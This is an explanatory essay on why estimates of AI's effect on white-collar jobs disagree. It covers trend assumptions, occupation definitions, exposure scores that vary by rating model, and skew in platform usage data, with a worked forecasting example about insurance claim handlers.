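In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US compared white-collar employment with its trend from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs and would have 33.4 million if the trend had continued. Of the 1.5 million difference, about 700,000 is a fall in white-collar employment since April 2023, and the other 800,000 are jobs that the trend would have added but that never existed. The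 difference is therefore not a count of layoffs, and the researchers say that the missing workers were never hired.

This method compares white-collar employment with its earlier trend instead of with other occupations. If that trend would have slowed anyway by a quarter of a percentage point a year after 2019, the expected number of jobs would be about 560,000 lower, and the gap would shrink by more than a third. Lucas's warning about estimated relations applies to trends too. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, so the white-collar shortfall is not an estimate of AI's effect on total employment either.

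The definition of white-collar work matters even more. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, an earlier analysis by Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, used data up to February 2026 and put the gap at three million jobs, twice the size. It counted everyone who works in finance, information, and professional and business services. About two million of the missing jobs are in professional and business services, a sector that includes cleaners and security guards who work for contractors but not accountants at hospitals, who are counted in healthcare. Neither figure is a mistake, but a reader who saw both headlines might think the gap had halved.

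### When a different score gives a different answer

Studies also disagree because their exposure scores differ. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Michelle Yin of Northwestern University describes giving the same O\*NET task descriptions to GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The share of occupations rated as having high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. When Yin and co-authors linked each set of ratings to local employment data in the same way, higher exposure predicted job losses with one model's ratings and job gains with another's.

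Newer models have more information about what AI can do, so some of the difference between GPT-4's and GPT-5's ratings could reflect real progress. That would not explain why employment over the same years appears to rise with exposure under one set of ratings and fall under another. A forecaster who used only one model could not detect this conflict.

Usage records have a similar weakness because they come from a company's customers, who differ from the workforce. Yin and Ogut (*Who Uses AI?*, 2026) rebuilt Massenkoff and McCrory's Anthropic measure ten times. They changed only the usage records, which came from several releases of Claude data and from Microsoft Copilot, and kept the task ratings, employment data and statistical method the same.

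The estimated effect of AI exposure on employment after 2022 varied by a factor of 1.9 across releases of usage records from Claude's consumer service. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with employment 0.12 percentage points lower using the earliest records and 0.22 points lower using the latest. Records of how businesses use Claude through their own software gave estimates of the opposite sign at every release, although the company and the AI models were the same and only the customers differed.

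Computer and mathematical workers make up 3.4% of American employment, but they produce 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business use. Food preparation workers are 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations. The effect of this on an estimate follows from a formula in the paper:

estimated effect = true effect × λκ ÷ (λ²κ + 1)

Here λ is how far the usage measure moves when an occupation's true exposure rises by one unit, and κ is the ratio of the variance in true exposure to the variance of the random noise in the measure. If κ is 4 and λ is 1, as it would be for a platform whose users mirror the workforce, the researcher's estimate is 80% of the true effect. If heavy use by exposed occupations raises λ to 2, the estimate falls to 47% of the true effect, and at 3 it falls to 32%. Collecting more conversations from the same customers does not help, because λ stays the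 same.

The formula cannot turn a loss into a gain unless λ is negative, so the change of sign needs another explanation. A measure that draws over half its records from computer work largely compares computer workers with everyone else. Dominski and colleagues cite research by Chandar, which found that software development grew and customer service declined until early 2025, although both are among the most exposed occupations. A score that gives extra weight to developers could therefore link AI with growth.

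Yin and Ogut correct for the mismatch by dividing each occupation's score by how over-represented it is on the platform. This shrinks the estimated effect by 93% for the Anthropic measure, making it indistinguishable from zero, and by 42% for Copilot, where it remains significant. It also weakens the link that Massenkoff and McCrory found between their measure and the official projections, from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points of growth per standard deviation. The correction accounts for which occupations use a platform, but not for which tasks they use it for, because nobody has representative data on that.

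The choice of measure would also matter for policy. When Yin and Ogut divided a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund according to the uncorrected ranking, 39% of the money went to occupations that the corrected ranking did not identify as exposed.

### Whether people adapted or the score was wrong

Employment figures alone can't show whether a forecast failed because the score was bad or because people adapted. In the original example, the forecaster expected the insurer to go from 100 handlers to 70. Suppose the insurer still has 100. The table calculates the number of handlers as N = Q × h ÷ T, where the number of claims (Q) and the hours per claim (h) are relative to their old levels and the working week (T) is unchanged.

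| What happened | Claims | Hours per claim | Handlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software saved no time | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| It saved 30%, and handlers spent the time checking its work and on longer phone calls | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| It saved 30%, and cheaper cover attracted more customers | 1.43 | 0.7 | 100 |
| It saved 30%, and a series of storms brought in more claims | 1.43 | 0.7 | 100 |

Only the top row is a measurement error, so a better score would have prevented that error alone. In the next two rows the insurer and its customers adapted, and in the last row the forecaster was unlucky. Total hours per claim are the same in the top two rows, so to distinguish them the forecaster would have to look at how handlers divide their time between tasks, even with complete records of claims and hours. Distinguishing the other two rows requires data on prices and the weather.

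In radiology, the capability forecast was roughly right and the employment forecast was clearly wrong, since hospitals use the tools and still want more radiologists. Denmark probably fits the second row, because users say they used the time they saved for other tasks. It may also partly fit the top row, because Humlum and Vestergaard point to experiments in which people overestimated how much time AI saved them.

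For American office work, the forecasting error looks more like a flaw in scores based on AI use than a result of people changing their behaviour. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on what AI could do but low on how much people use it, so a forecaster who relied on usage records would have rated some of these jobs as fairly safe. Dominski and colleagues found that most of the fall in young workers came from office and administrative jobs. Clerks may use AI little because their employers have bought software that does the work without them, and that work doesn't appear in a chatbot's records.
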